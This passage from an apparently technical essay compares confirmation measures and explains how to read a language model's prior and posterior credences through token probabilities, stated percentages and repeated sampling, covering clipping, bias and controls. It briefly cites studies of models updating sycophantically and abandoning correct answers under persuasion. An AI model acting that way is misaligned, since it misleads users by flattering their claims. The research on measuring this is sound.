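P(E₁ and E₂|H) = P(E₁|H) × P(E₂|H),

and the same holds with not-H in place of H. The likelihood ratio for both together is then the product of the two separate ratios, so

l(H, E₁ and E₂) = l(H, E₁) + l(H, E₂).

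d fails this test even though its successive values always add up to the total change. If a credence goes from 0.50 to 0.80 and then to 0.97, the differences of 0.30 and 0.17 add up to 0.47. The logarithm of r adds up in the same way. With l, each term on the right is also the value the evidence would have had on its own, from any starting point.

Suppose a model that follows Bayes' rule starts at 0.50 and receives two conditionally independent items, with likelihood ratios of 4 and 9. The weaker item has a d of 0.30 if it comes first, when it raises the credence from 0.50 to 0.80, but a d of 0.073 if it comes second, when it raises the credence from 0.90 to 0.973. Its l is 1.39 in either order. The dependence on order makes d hard to use for measuring how much weight a model gave to one argument in a long conversation, because the result varies with what the model had already read.

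Only multiples of l have this property, given mild assumptions. If the value of an item doesn't depend on the prior, it can depend only on the likelihood ratio. Let g(x) be the value of an item with likelihood ratio x. The likelihood ratios of independent items multiply and their values must add, so g(xy) = g(x) + g(y), and the only continuous functions that satisfy this are multiples of the logarithm. Someone who thinks that support should depend on the prior will reject the argument's starting assumption.

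Conditional independence is also less common than it seems. Two people who read the same mistaken guidebook are not independent witnesses to a bridge's age. Even witnesses who share no source can fail the condition if the hypothesis has several alternatives. Suppose the hypothesis is that a bridge was built before 1900, and that otherwise it dates from either 1905 or 1990, with equal probability. People call the bridge pre-1900 80% of the time if it is, 35% of the time if it dates from 1905, and 5% of the time if it dates from 1990. The last two rates average 20%, so one such remark has a likelihood ratio of 4. Two remarks from people who judge separately have a combined ratio of only about 10, not 16, because the first remark makes 1905 more likely than 1990 if the bridge is newer, and people are more likely to misjudge a bridge from 1905. The logarithms of the ratios still add, but the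 second remark's ratio has to be calculated given the first remark.

### Dependence on the prior

José Zalabardo argued in 2009 that the likelihood ratio is the right measure, using an example from George Schlesinger. In the first case, an inspection reveals a flaw in a type of aircraft, which raises the probability of a crash on a single flight from one in a billion to one in a hundred. In the second, unusual weather raises the risk that a soldier will die on a glider mission from 26% to 27%. The value of d is about 0.01 in both cases, but Schlesinger and Zalabardo find it obvious that the inspection is much stronger evidence. Both r and the likelihood ratio reflect this difference, since each is about ten million for the aircraft and about 1.05 or less for the glider.

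Roche (2016), in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination*, changes one detail so that the weather raises the soldier's risk from 1% to 99%. The weather report then seems to be far stronger evidence than the inspection, and d ranks them the same way, at 0.98 against 0.01. But r is only 99 for the soldier and the likelihood ratio is 9,801, both still far below the aircraft's ten million. Intuitions about extreme probabilities evidently support d in some cases and ratios in others, so it's hard to see how such examples could settle which measure is better.

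Zalabardo used medical symptoms to choose between r and the likelihood ratio. Wheezing and a dry cough are both common in people with asthma, but wheezing is rarer in people without it, so wheezing is the better evidence for asthma. Both measures give that result. Zalabardo then extended the principle to different diseases. If weight loss is as common in lung cancer as wheezing is in asthma, but occurs more often in people without the disease, then wheezing should support asthma more than weight loss supports lung cancer. The likelihood ratio always gives this result if the symptoms sometimes accompany the diseases, but r can reverse it when the two diseases have different prior probabilities.

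Iranzo and Martínez de Lejarza (2013) replied that an example without numbers does not show that priors are irrelevant to the degree of support. Roche supplies numbers that make the extended principle look doubtful. In this example, two hypotheses have priors of 0.99 and 0.05, and each has evidence that is certain to appear if the hypothesis is true. The false-positive rates are 0.000005 for the first and 0.00001 for the second, so both posteriors are almost 1. The likelihood ratio is 200,000 for the first hypothesis and 100,000 for the second, while d is about 0.01 for the first and 0.95 for the second.

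Roche thinks the measures quantify different things. A person designing a test for a disease wants results that separate the sick from the healthy. If two tests always detect their diseases, one with a 5% false positive rate is better than one with a 10% rate, even if the better test is for a common disease and so changes the doctor's mind less. The likelihood ratio measures how well the evidence discriminates between a hypothesis and its negation, while d and r measure how much the evidence raises the hypothesis's probability. Roche sees no need to choose between these, and his distinction partly meets Brössel's demand that pluralists show why two measures are necessary.

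There is a good argument that support should not depend on the probability of the evidence once the prior and posterior are fixed. In the bridge example, s was 0.60 for a remark with a probability of 0.50. If we add the irrelevant news that a fair coin somewhere landed heads, the posterior and d stay the same, but the combined evidence has a probability of only 0.25, and s drops by a third, to 0.40. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, credits this objection to David Atkinson and uses it to rule out every measure that depends on how probable the evidence was.

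Defenders of s have a different purpose. When a person is already almost sure of some evidence, learning it can hardly change any credence, so d is close to 0 however important the evidence is, but s can still be high. Roche quotes Joyce's view that s and d are "contrasting, but equally legitimate" ways of thinking about relevance.

### An argument from measurement scales

Vassend also offers the most ambitious argument for l, which is that no other measure could provide an interval scale. An ordinal scale only puts values in order, while on an interval scale the differences between values are meaningful too. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30. Researchers assume at least an interval scale when they average updates or say that one model's lead over another is small.

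Credences are always somewhat arbitrary. Someone who looks at a dark sky and puts the chance of rain at 75% could as reasonably have said 74% or 76%. Vassend infers that gaps between a measure's values are meaningful only if small variations in the prior or posterior have the same effect on the measure wherever they occur. If a small variation in a low prior affected the measure much more than the same variation in a high prior, equal gaps would not mean the same thing.

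The theorem needs an account of what counts as "the same" small variation. An extra 0.05 is small for a credence of 0.5 but enormous for one of 0.00001. Vassend therefore scales the variation by x(1 − x), where x is the credence, so that it shrinks toward both ends and is the same for a claim and its negation. Write f(x, y) for the measure, where x is the prior and y the posterior. The requirement for the prior is

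f(x + x(1 − x)ε, y) − f(x, y) = g(ε),

where ε sets the size of the variation and g does not depend on x or y. Dividing by x(1 − x)ε and letting ε shrink to 0 gives

∂f/∂x = g′(0) / [x(1 − x)].

The function whose slope is 1/[x(1 − x)] is log [x/(1 − x)], the log-odds. The measure must therefore be a constant times the prior log-odds plus a term for the posterior, and the same reasoning shows that the posterior term is a constant times the posterior log-odds. Since the measure has to be 0 whenever prior and posterior are equal, the two constants must be equal and opposite. The result is

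f(x, y) = k × (log-odds of y − log-odds of x),

with k positive. For an agent that follows Bayes' rule, this is l multiplied by a constant.

The proof needs a small repair because the requirement, as written, covers variations of any size, and l does not satisfy it. With ε at 0.1, the log-odds shift by about 0.095 when the credence is near 0 and by about 0.105 when it is near 1. The theorem rules out every measure except l, so no measure can satisfy the requirement exactly. The proof is valid if the requirement covers only the limit of very small variations and excludes credences of exactly 0 and 1.

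The result depends much more on the choice of x(1 − x). Vassend acknowledges that the same argument gives d if a small variation has the same absolute size at every credence, and the logarithm of r if its size is proportional to the credence. He counts this against d and r because he considers both to be poor accounts of how credences vary. The proportional account does seem poor, since it treats a claim and its negation differently.

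But other accounts besides x(1 − x) also treat them alike. Vassend argues in part that people often base credences on observed frequencies, whose variance is proportional to x(1 − x). The usual size of a sampling error is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Replacing x(1 − x) with √[x(1 − x)] in the derivation gives a different measure, the change in the arcsine of the square root of the credence. Statisticians have long used the arcsine square-root transformation for proportions. For the three updates with a likelihood ratio of 4 from priors of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95, twice that change is 0.41, 0.64 and 0.22, so the measure's behaviour is between that of d and l. Vassend could object that adding such an error to a credence of 0.99 might take it above 1. Large errors could do this, but the proof depends only on vanishingly small ones.

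An interval scale also may not require errors to be the same size across its range. A thermometer may be less accurate in extreme cold than at room temperature, but degrees Celsius still form an interval scale. Uneven errors make some gaps harder to measure without making them meaningless.

Vassend claims only that if any measure of confirmation has an interval scale, it is l. He leaves open the possibility that none does. Even so, anyone who averages values of d and interprets the differences between them needs to justify doing so, which is easy for a researcher who cares about percentage points for their own sake. The argument gives a reasonable motivation for using l, but it doesn't show that the other measures are mistaken.

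### The case for d, r and z

The best argument for d may be that its units mean something outside confirmation theory. If a ticket pays £1 when a claim is true, its expected value rises by d pounds when the credence rises by d. A change from 0.98 to 0.99 adds a penny to the ticket's expected value, as does a change from 0.50 to 0.51, although the log-odds changes are about 0.70 and 0.04. For someone who has to bet on the claim at fixed stakes, the change in expected value is what matters. d also has an expected value of 0 for an agent that follows Bayes' rule, which makes it useful for testing updates when the likelihoods are unknown.

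The ratio r has fewer defenders, but Peter Milne argued in 1996 that its logarithm is "the one true measure of confirmation". He proved that only log r satisfies a set of five constraints. The first, which is uncontroversial, is that the measure is positive exactly when the evidence raises the probability. *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure* (Huber, 2008) showed that a slight variation of the argument yields l instead. Milne's proof is only as persuasive as its constraints, which evidently don't favour log r by much.

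A more intuitive defence of r starts from prediction, since r is also the factor by which the hypothesis changes the probability of the evidence. Quantum mechanics predicts the Stark effect, and so does quantum mechanics combined with the claim that a church president is infallible. If support depends only on how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence, both hypotheses receive equal support, and the tie that troubled Earman is correct. This position is coherent, but it doesn't help with r's lack of hypothesis symmetry, which is the more serious problem for measuring updates.

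The argument for z comes from deductive logic. Crupi and colleagues propose that a measure should have a given symmetry exactly when logical proof and refutation have it. A jack proves that a card is a face card, but a face card doesn't prove that the card is a jack, so support should not be the same in both directions. But an ace rules out a face card just as a face card rules out an ace, so counter-evidence should be the same in both directions. None of the eight other measures they considered has exactly the symmetries that this principle requires.

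They extend the point to evidence that falls short of proof. One device reports whether a card is an ace, another reports whether it is a face card, and each is right 95% of the time. The report "ace" counts against the report "face card", and they see no reason for the strength of the evidence to differ between the two directions. If the devices err independently, z is about −0.47 in both directions, while l is −0.78 for "ace" as evidence against "face card" and −0.69 for the reverse. However, few people can have a firm intuition that the two values of l should be equal.

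The same feature causes trouble with irrelevant additions. When a credence falls, z equals r − 1, so z gives two hypotheses the same value whenever r does. For example, if evidence lowers the credence in H from 0.4 to 0.2 and in "H and I" from 0.04 to 0.02, z is −0.5 for both. When evidence supports H, however, an irrelevant addition reduces z. Brössel found that z was the only one of the nine measures to pass this test for support and fail it for counter-evidence.

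### How people judge evidence

Psychologists have asked which measure best matches ordinary judgments. Tentori, Crupi, Bonini and Osherson ran the main experiment in 2007, and Crupi and colleagues later tested z on the same data. For each of the 26 participants, the experimenters secretly chose one of two urns at random. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. The participants saw ten balls drawn without replacement, and after each draw they judged how strongly the outcome counted for or against each urn.

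The researchers calculated each measure's prediction for every draw, then correlated the predictions with each person's ten judgments. These are the average correlations, with the likelihood ratio in Kemeny and Oppenheim's bounded form.

| Predictor | Judgments about urn A | Judgments about urn B |
|---|---|---|
| z | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| Likelihood ratio (bounded form) | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| r | 0.619 | 0.557 |
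| s | 0.594 | 0.613 |
| d | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| Posterior probability | 0.488 | 0.508 |

The posterior did worst, so people were not just reporting how probable they now thought each urn was. The measure d also did substantially worse than the two best measures, and the arithmetic of the urns suggests why. If the first three balls are all black, the values of d in favour of urn A fall from 0.17 to 0.14 to 0.09, because the credence is approaching 1, while the likelihood ratio rises slightly, from 2 to 2.15. The judgments of people who feel that the third black ball is about as strong evidence as the first will therefore fit the likelihood ratio much better than d.

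The experiment barely distinguishes z from the likelihood ratio. The measure z did better for 18 of the 26 participants, but the average difference was not statistically significant for urn A and was borderline for urn B. This is unsurprising, since z and the bounded likelihood ratio are equal when the prior is 0.50, as it was before the first draw. Correlations depend on a measure's numerical values as well as how it ranks cases, so the plain logarithm l could have scored differently from the bounded version. The predictions also used correct Bayesian probabilities, which may not have matched the participants' own credences.

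Later psychologists have mostly adopted the likelihood ratio. Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues (2021), for example, model how people judge the impact of evidence with a bounded version of it, and cite the urn experiment in support. There is also older evidence against r as a description of human judgment. Osherson and colleagues (1990) found that people don't generally think a premise supports a conclusion as strongly as the conclusion supports the premise, whereas r makes the two equal.

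These formulas may not fully describe how people judge support. Each uses only the probabilities of the four combinations of E and H being true or false. Tentori, Crupi and Osherson found in *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation* that judgments of support also vary with second-order probability, which is uncertainty about what the probabilities are. Two people could agree on all four probabilities and still judge the evidence differently if one had arrived at them by counting and the other by guessing.

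## Reading probabilities from a model, and how errors affect each measure

Every measure described so far takes the prior and posterior as given. For a language model, a researcher has to obtain both through prompts, and changing the method between the two can look like an update. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares four readings of a model's confidence: the probabilities of its answer tokens, the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, a percentage the model states, and verbal hedges. Researchers can also add up the log-probabilities of a whole phrase.

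### Answer tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. A researcher can state a claim, ask for "Yes" or "No", and read the probabilities of those two tokens at the start of the reply. Suppose "Yes" has 0.60, "No" has 0.15, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.25. Dividing the probability of "Yes" by the total for the two answers gives a credence in the claim of 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. The log-odds are ln(0.60/0.15), or 1.39. Both results would be the same if "Yes" had only 0.0004 and "No" only 0.0001, although the model would then almost certainly write something else. Researchers should therefore also report the total probability of the permitted answers.

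Models can also favour an answer because of its label or position. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B compare the sizes of two circles. When the image supported both answers equally, their fitted curve predicted that the model would choose "BELOW" only about 12.5% of the time (odds of 1 to 7).

Suppose a bias of this size affects a model whose credence should rise from 0.50 to 0.80. The measured odds go from 1/7 to 4/7, so the readings are 0.125 and 0.364. The difference d is then 0.24 instead of 0.30, r is 2.9 instead of 1.6, and z is 0.27 instead of 0.60. The log-odds change is still 1.39, because a constant bias in log-odds cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. A researcher can reduce the error in the other measures by asking each question with the answers in both orders and averaging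 the two log-odds. *Represented but misread* (2026) reads log-odds from answer tokens and includes answer order as a factor in its design.

The log-odds change depends on the scale of the model's logits (the raw scores that determine token probabilities). Two models can therefore differ in their raw log-odds changes just because one has more extreme logits. Kumaran and colleagues divided the difference between the two answers' logits by a "temperature", which they fitted so that the resulting confidence matched the model's accuracy. A temperature of 2 halves every log-odds change.

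This method needs access to token probabilities, which companies increasingly withhold. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models have never returned them and Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.1 Pro, while several GPT releases still do. Even when a model returns token probabilities, they can be incomplete, as *Jev in Medicine* (2026) found for GPT-6 Sol with reasoning switched off. If "Yes" appears in the returned list and "No" does not, the log-odds cannot be computed exactly.

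Reasoning also makes a model's probabilities harder to read. Kumaran and colleagues note that a reasoning model has no well-defined answer logit until it commits to an answer, and that the signal saturates afterwards. If the reasoning ends with "so the bridge opened before 1900", the next "Yes" may have a probability of almost 1, however doubtful the reasoning was. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of models' reliability, points out that first-token probabilities do not measure the probability of the answer a model eventually gives after reasoning, so they cannot be used instead.

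*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore used token probabilities for models without reasoning and stated probabilities for reasoning models. This is practical, but any difference between the two groups may come from how the probabilities were measured.

### Whole phrases

Some hypotheses take more than one token to express. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) gave models a text about literature that ended with "My favourite author is" and calculated the probability of each continuation, "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen". The probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.09. In practice, one adds the natural logarithms of the probabilities, which total −2.41 in this example.

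The calculation was then repeated with the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" inserted. The update is the change in the logarithm of the ratio of Shakespeare's probability to Austen's. The measure uses a ratio because the list of possible authors is open-ended, so there is no complete set of answers to normalise over.

A phrase's probability also depends on wording. A model may divide its probability for Shakespeare between "William Shakespeare", "Shakespeare" and other forms. If the full name's share stays the same, it cancels in the log-ratio change. But if the evidence contains "William Shakespeare", that share may rise simply because models tend to repeat phrases. The same could happen when a user's remark repeats the words of the claim. Imran and colleagues also caution that it is unclear whether these sums reflect the beliefs on which a model would act.

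Some researchers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers do not get low scores just for being long. This is a poor choice for measuring updates. If the probability of a three-token phrase doubles, its geometric mean rises by a factor of only 1.26, so the measured change in log-probability is a third of the actual change.

The surrounding prompt can matter more than any of this. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) scored the same answers in different contexts, using five open models and four sets of questions. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. If these were values of a single credence, the odds would have risen by a factor of about 16 with no new evidence. Most of the shift in their comparisons came from the instruction, and little from where the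 answer began. The prompts for the prior and the posterior should therefore differ only in the evidence.

### Stated numbers and repeated answers

Asking for a percentage works with any model, including those that reason before answering. The program that reads the reply needs clear rules for interpreting numbers, since "1" could mean 1% or certainty, and for handling unusable replies. *From Prompts to Posteriors* recorded unusable replies as 0.5. This did no harm because fewer than one in a thousand replies were unusable, but frequent substitutions would look like updates toward 0.5.

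The probabilities that models state are usually coarse. Hsiao describes how they tend to cluster at round values, and Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, counted fewer than 100 distinct values from each model that stated its probabilities on the biology benchmark EDB-Bio. Some prompts make the scale even coarser, such as the one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which offered models ten phrases, the highest of which, "Almost certain", covered everything from 0.9 to 1.0. Researchers can get a finer reading when token probabilities are available. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state their confidence, calculates the probability of each number from 0 to 100 just before the model writes one. A researcher could take the mean of that distribution instead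 of the number the model writes.

The wording of a claim also affects the confidence that models state. Kim and Kang gave models correct answers to trivia questions, each in two accepted forms. On average, the models' stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the dataset's standard form than for the first alternative it listed.

Asking a model for a number may change the result. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), a study of persuasion, found that models gave up correct answers sooner when they also had to report their confidence. Huang and colleagues checked each model's answer in a separate prompt and kept that exchange out of the conversation so that it could not influence the next turn.

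The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 16 of 20 replies are "Yes", the reading is 0.80. For a model that answers without reasoning, sampled at the standard temperature of 1, this frequency approaches the token probability, so the method is a slow substitute when a company doesn't provide token probabilities. A lower temperature pushes the frequency toward 0 or 1. At a temperature of 0.6, a token probability of 0.80 produces "Yes" about 91% of the time. If the model reasons before answering, the frequency may not measure its credence at all. A model with a credence of 0.60 in "Yes" will say "Yes" every time if its reasoning always leads to the more probable answer.

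### How far the methods disagree

The best method seems to depend on the model and the task. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, using expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In English the two methods did about equally well. In African languages the error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. Models chose the same option under both prompts on only 73% of the questions in African languages, so on the rest the two figures describe confidence in different answers.

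Hsiao found the opposite advantage in newer GPT models asked to judge the quality of summaries. Their stated confidence held up better than token-based scores on the more subjective criteria. However, Hsiao's preferred prompt for stated confidence warned the model about overconfidence and asked it to argue both sides, while the prompt for token scores did neither. The result supports that combination of prompt and method over the older one, but doesn't show that stated confidence is generally better.

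For studies of updating, the more serious risk is that the choice of method determines whether they find an update. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o "coincidental" evidence, which reached the right answer through guesswork or vague memory. Confidence rose slightly when measured by token probability or repeated sampling, but the confidence levels the models stated did not change significantly.

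### How errors pass into the measures

If a reading of p is wrong by a small amount e, the difference d is also wrong by e, whatever p is. The log-odds have a slope of 1/[p(1−p)], so their error is about e/[p(1−p)]. This is 4e at a credence of 0.50 and about 101e at 0.99, which is about 25 times as large.

Rounding creates more uncertainty in log-odds near 0% or 100% than near 50%. If a model rounds to the nearest percentage point, a stated 50% could represent anything from 49.5% to 50.5%, a range of 0.04 in log-odds. A stated 99% covers 98.5% to 99.5%, a range of 1.11, which is almost as large as the 1.39 shift produced by evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The range in d is one percentage point for both. If a model uses only multiples of five, a stated 95% covers a range of 1.15 in log-odds, compared with 0.20 for a stated 50%.

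The probability ratio r is unstable near 0. If a model's probability rises from 1% to 10%, both rounded to the nearest percent, r is 10, but the unrounded numbers could give anything from 6.3 to 21. Near 1, rounding hardly affects r.

Random errors can bias the average of the normalised difference z, because a rise and the reverse fall do not cancel. Suppose a model's credence is 0.98 and the evidence has no effect, but each reading is 0.97 or 0.99 with equal probability. Over many items, the average d and the average log-odds change are both 0, because rises and falls are equally common and equally large. But a rise from 0.97 to 0.99 covers two thirds of the distance to certainty, so its z is 0.67, while the reverse fall has a z of −0.02. The average z is 0.16, which looks like a real movement toward the claim. The measure r has a similar bias near 0, where a threefold rise and the reverse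 fall average more than 1. Taking the logarithm of r removes this bias.

Since s is d/P(not-E), a one-point error in d becomes a ten-point error in s when P(E) is 0.90.

Saturation also limits what a study can detect. If a model already states 100%, supporting evidence cannot raise its credence, and lower credences can have unequal room to rise and fall. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) tested this by giving Qwen3-8B matched evidence that an intensive-care patient's breathing had improved or worsened, then comparing the changes in its estimated risk that the patient would need a ventilator.

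With subtle evidence, worsening moved the estimate by 4.8 points more than improvement did. When each change is divided by the room available in that direction, which is the same calculation as z, improvement had the slightly larger effect. With strong evidence, worsening had the larger effect by both measures. The choice between d and z therefore affects whether the model appears to respond more to bad news when the evidence is subtle, but not when it is strong.

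### Clipping

The log-odds of a stated 100% are infinite, so researchers usually clip extreme values, replacing them with a limit such as 0.99. Limits of 0 and 1, which Atwell and colleagues describe, still leave the log-odds undefined at both ends. With any other limits, the results depend on the values chosen. If a model goes from 50% to a stated 100%, its log-odds change by 4.6 with a limit of 0.99, 6.9 with 0.999 and 9.2 with 0.9999.

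Models give extreme probabilities too often to ignore. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short description of a scene, a statement about it, and a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. When asked directly for a probability, the three main models answered at most 5% or at least 95% in between 25% of cases (gpt-6.1-sol) and 42% of cases (the small open model OLMo-2).

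A few stated probabilities of 100% can decide which of two models appears to update more. Suppose both start at 0.50 on ten claims. Model A moves to 0.90 on all ten. Model B stays at 0.50 on seven and moves to a stated 100% on the other three.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average d | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Average log-odds change, limit 0.99 | 2.20 | 1.38 |
| Average log-odds change, limit 0.999 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
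| Average log-odds change, limit 0.9999 | 2.20 | 2.76 |
| Median log-odds change, any of these limits | 2.20 | 0 |

Model B moves further on average only with the widest limit. The models' answers are no basis for choosing one limit over another, because when a model gives whole percentages, an answer of 100% could stand for any probability above 99.5%.

Clipping can also erase or create updates near the ends of the scale. If a model moves from 0.99 to a stated 100%, the update disappears with a limit of 0.99, but counts as 2.3 in natural log odds with a limit of 0.999 and 4.6 with a limit of 0.9999.

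Frequencies have the same problem when every sample agrees. One solution, called smoothing, is to add a small number of imaginary "Yes" and "No" answers before calculating the odds. With ten "Yes" answers out of ten, adding one of each gives log-odds of ln 11, or 2.4, while adding a tenth of each gives 4.6. *OPPO* (2026), a training method that converts success rates to log-odds, reports that weak smoothing produces extreme values when all attempts in a group succeed or fail. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds 0.5 to each of two evidence scores before taking the logarithm of their ratio, to prevent infinite weights. Smoothing is gentler than clipping, but the analyst still has to choose how much to add.

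### Remedies and their costs

At a minimum, a study that uses log-odds should report its clipping limit and repeat the analysis with other limits. This takes little work, and readers need to know if the conclusion changes with the limit. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) ran this check on the log-likelihood scores of single remarks in a negotiation. Limits of ±3 or wider gave identical results because no score was beyond ±3.

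Repeated sampling reduces random error, but estimating log-odds precisely takes many more samples when the credence is near 0 or 1. With n sampled answers, the standard error of a frequency is √[p(1−p)/n], so the standard error of its log-odds is about 1/√[np(1−p)]. At a credence of 0.50, 100 samples give a standard error of 0.2 in log-odds. The same precision at 0.99 takes about 2,500 samples, and with only 100 there is a 37% chance that all of them agree.

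Averaging repeated stated numbers takes less compute. It can also change the result substantially. Atwell and colleagues found that it reduced a small Llama model's sycophancy score by more than half. The result also depends on whether you average before or after converting to log-odds. For readings of 90%, 95%, 95%, 99% and 99%, averaging the probabilities first gives log-odds of 3.08, while averaging the log-odds gives 3.46. Averaging the probabilities first prevents a single 100% reading from making the result infinite. Neither method corrects a bias that affects every reading.

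Jhang tried to reduce extreme answers by asking for five weighted estimates in one reply and taking their weighted mean. For OLMo-2, the share of extreme answers fell from 42% to 5%, but the average movement in the expected direction also fell, from 20.0 points to 6.3. Movement in the wrong direction became more common, rising from about 16% of updates to about 40%. The loss of expected movement was much smaller for gpt-6.1-sol, from 25.3 points to 22.8, while its share of extreme answers fell from 25% to 14%. For detecting updates, the weighted mean was worse than the extreme answers it reduced, at least for OLMo-2, the smaller model.

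Jhang's design usefully keeps errors in reading the prior out of its main measure. Each statement came with one sentence that supported it and one that weakened it, and the measure was half the difference between the two posteriors, so the prior cancels. The same calculation works with log-odds. The measure cannot show whether the model responded more to the supporting sentence or the weakening one, because that comparison needs the prior.

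Excluding items with a posterior near 0 or 1 can introduce a new bias, because it removes many of the largest updates. Selecting by the prior is safer but can still introduce bias. If a researcher keeps only items with a prior reading of at least 0.95, some will have qualified through random error, and their next reading will tend to be lower even without any evidence. Researchers can avoid this by selecting items with one reading and measuring the prior with a fresh one. Huang and colleagues kept only questions on which GPT-4o was at least 95% confident, then tested six models on them. They counted changed answers, which avoids the large log-odds errors that such confident items would cause.

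Clipping has little effect on the median as long as it affects fewer than half the updates. But the median is unreliable for detecting rare, drastic changes of mind. In the table above, Model B's median is 0 even though it became certain of three claims.

### Controls with irrelevant text

A model's answer may change just because the prompt is longer or the question is asked again. To measure this baseline drift, a researcher repeats the experiment with text irrelevant to the claim.

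In some studies the drift is close to zero. Zeng and Zhang found that neutral text did not change the estimated risk, while text that repeated known facts changed it by 0.74 points on average. Evidence that the patient was getting worse raised it by 16 to 45 points. However, their prompt included the model's previous estimate, so the model could repeat that number. Drift could be larger in an experiment that asks for each probability without showing the previous one.

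*Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) had models choose which of two patients to treat. It used three controls: whether each patient's case number was odd or even, a sentence stating that there was no further clinical information, and no added sentence. None produced a systematic shift. That rules out a large consistent drift, but random movements in both directions could still average to zero.

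*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports less reassuring results. An irrelevant administrative sentence moved two models' answer distributions by averages of 0.047 and 0.072 in total variation, which equals the size of d for a yes-or-no question. These shifts are small compared with a real update of 0.30, but a reported effect of 0.05 could be entirely due to this sensitivity to irrelevant text.

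Kim and colleagues tested irrelevant evidence by giving models the supporting text for a different question in the same dataset. GPT-4o's average stated confidence on science questions fell from 0.925 to 0.861, a drop that would halve the odds if it occurred in a single credence. Text from a different field caused less drift. The averages measure confidence in whichever answer the model gave, and accuracy also fell slightly, so some of the drop may come from changed answers. The model may also treat the supplied text as a sign that it misunderstood the question.

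A good control therefore matches the real evidence in length, position and apparent speaker, and differs only in relevance. If the evidence is a user's remark that a bridge opened before 1900, the control could be a remark of the same length about the colour of the railings. The control should use the same claims as the main experiment, because the drift in log-odds depends on where the credences start. A drift of −0.064 in probability changes the log-odds by −0.69 when the credence starts at 0.925, but by only −0.26 when it starts at 0.50. Subtracting the average change with the control from the average change with the evidence estimates the effect of the remark's content.

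## Comparing an update with the model's own likelihoods

A control with irrelevant text shows how much of an update comes from the content of the evidence, but not whether the update was the right size. That depends on how strong the evidence was, which often nobody knows. A researcher can instead use the model's own estimate of its strength. This takes separate prompts for the prior, the posterior, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then gives a check on the four answers:

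gap = (posterior log-odds − prior log-odds) − log [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)].

The gap is 0 if the model's answers are consistent and positive if the model moved further toward the claim than its own likelihoods justify. The gap is about 0.7 in the earlier bridge example, where the model's stated likelihoods were 90% and 45%. Atwell and colleagues collect the same four quantities to study sycophancy.

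This comparison tests coherence, meaning whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, but not whether they are accurate. A model that gives every user's remark a likelihood ratio of 50, and updates accordingly, has a gap of 0 however unreliable its users are.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran and colleagues turned this check into a score for base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. Their hypotheses are "classes", such as the possible favourite authors in the example described earlier, and they compare two classes at a time. For classes c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' rule gives

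P(c₁|x) / P(c₂|x) = [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] × [P(x|c₁) / P(x|c₂)].

The expected update is the log-likelihood ratio, log [P(x|c₁) / P(x|c₂)], calculated by putting the author first and measuring the probability that "I prefer reading" continues with "social observers". If this probability is 0.001 after Shakespeare and 0.004 after Austen, the expected update is ln(1/4), or −1.39. The observed update is the change in the log of the ratio between the two authors' probabilities when the preference comes first. If Shakespeare was three times as probable as Austen without the preference and 1.5 times as probable with it, the observed update is −0.69, which is in the right direction but half the expected size.

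The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between expected and observed updates over the whole dataset. Imran and colleagues had GPT-4o write material for ten categories, each with at least five classes, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening conversations. This produced 6,460 cases, but they are far from independent, because five classes make ten pairs and four of their log ratios determine the other six.

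The table shows the smallest and largest models they list for each family. The slope comes from a line fitted to the observed updates against the expected ones.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.2 and 12 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 64% and 74% |
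| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10.3 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8.0 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 74% and 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 14.8 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 | 74% and 76% |

Across all the models tested, the BCC had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of parameter count. It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks. These results are strong evidence that larger base models are more coherent, up to about 15 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

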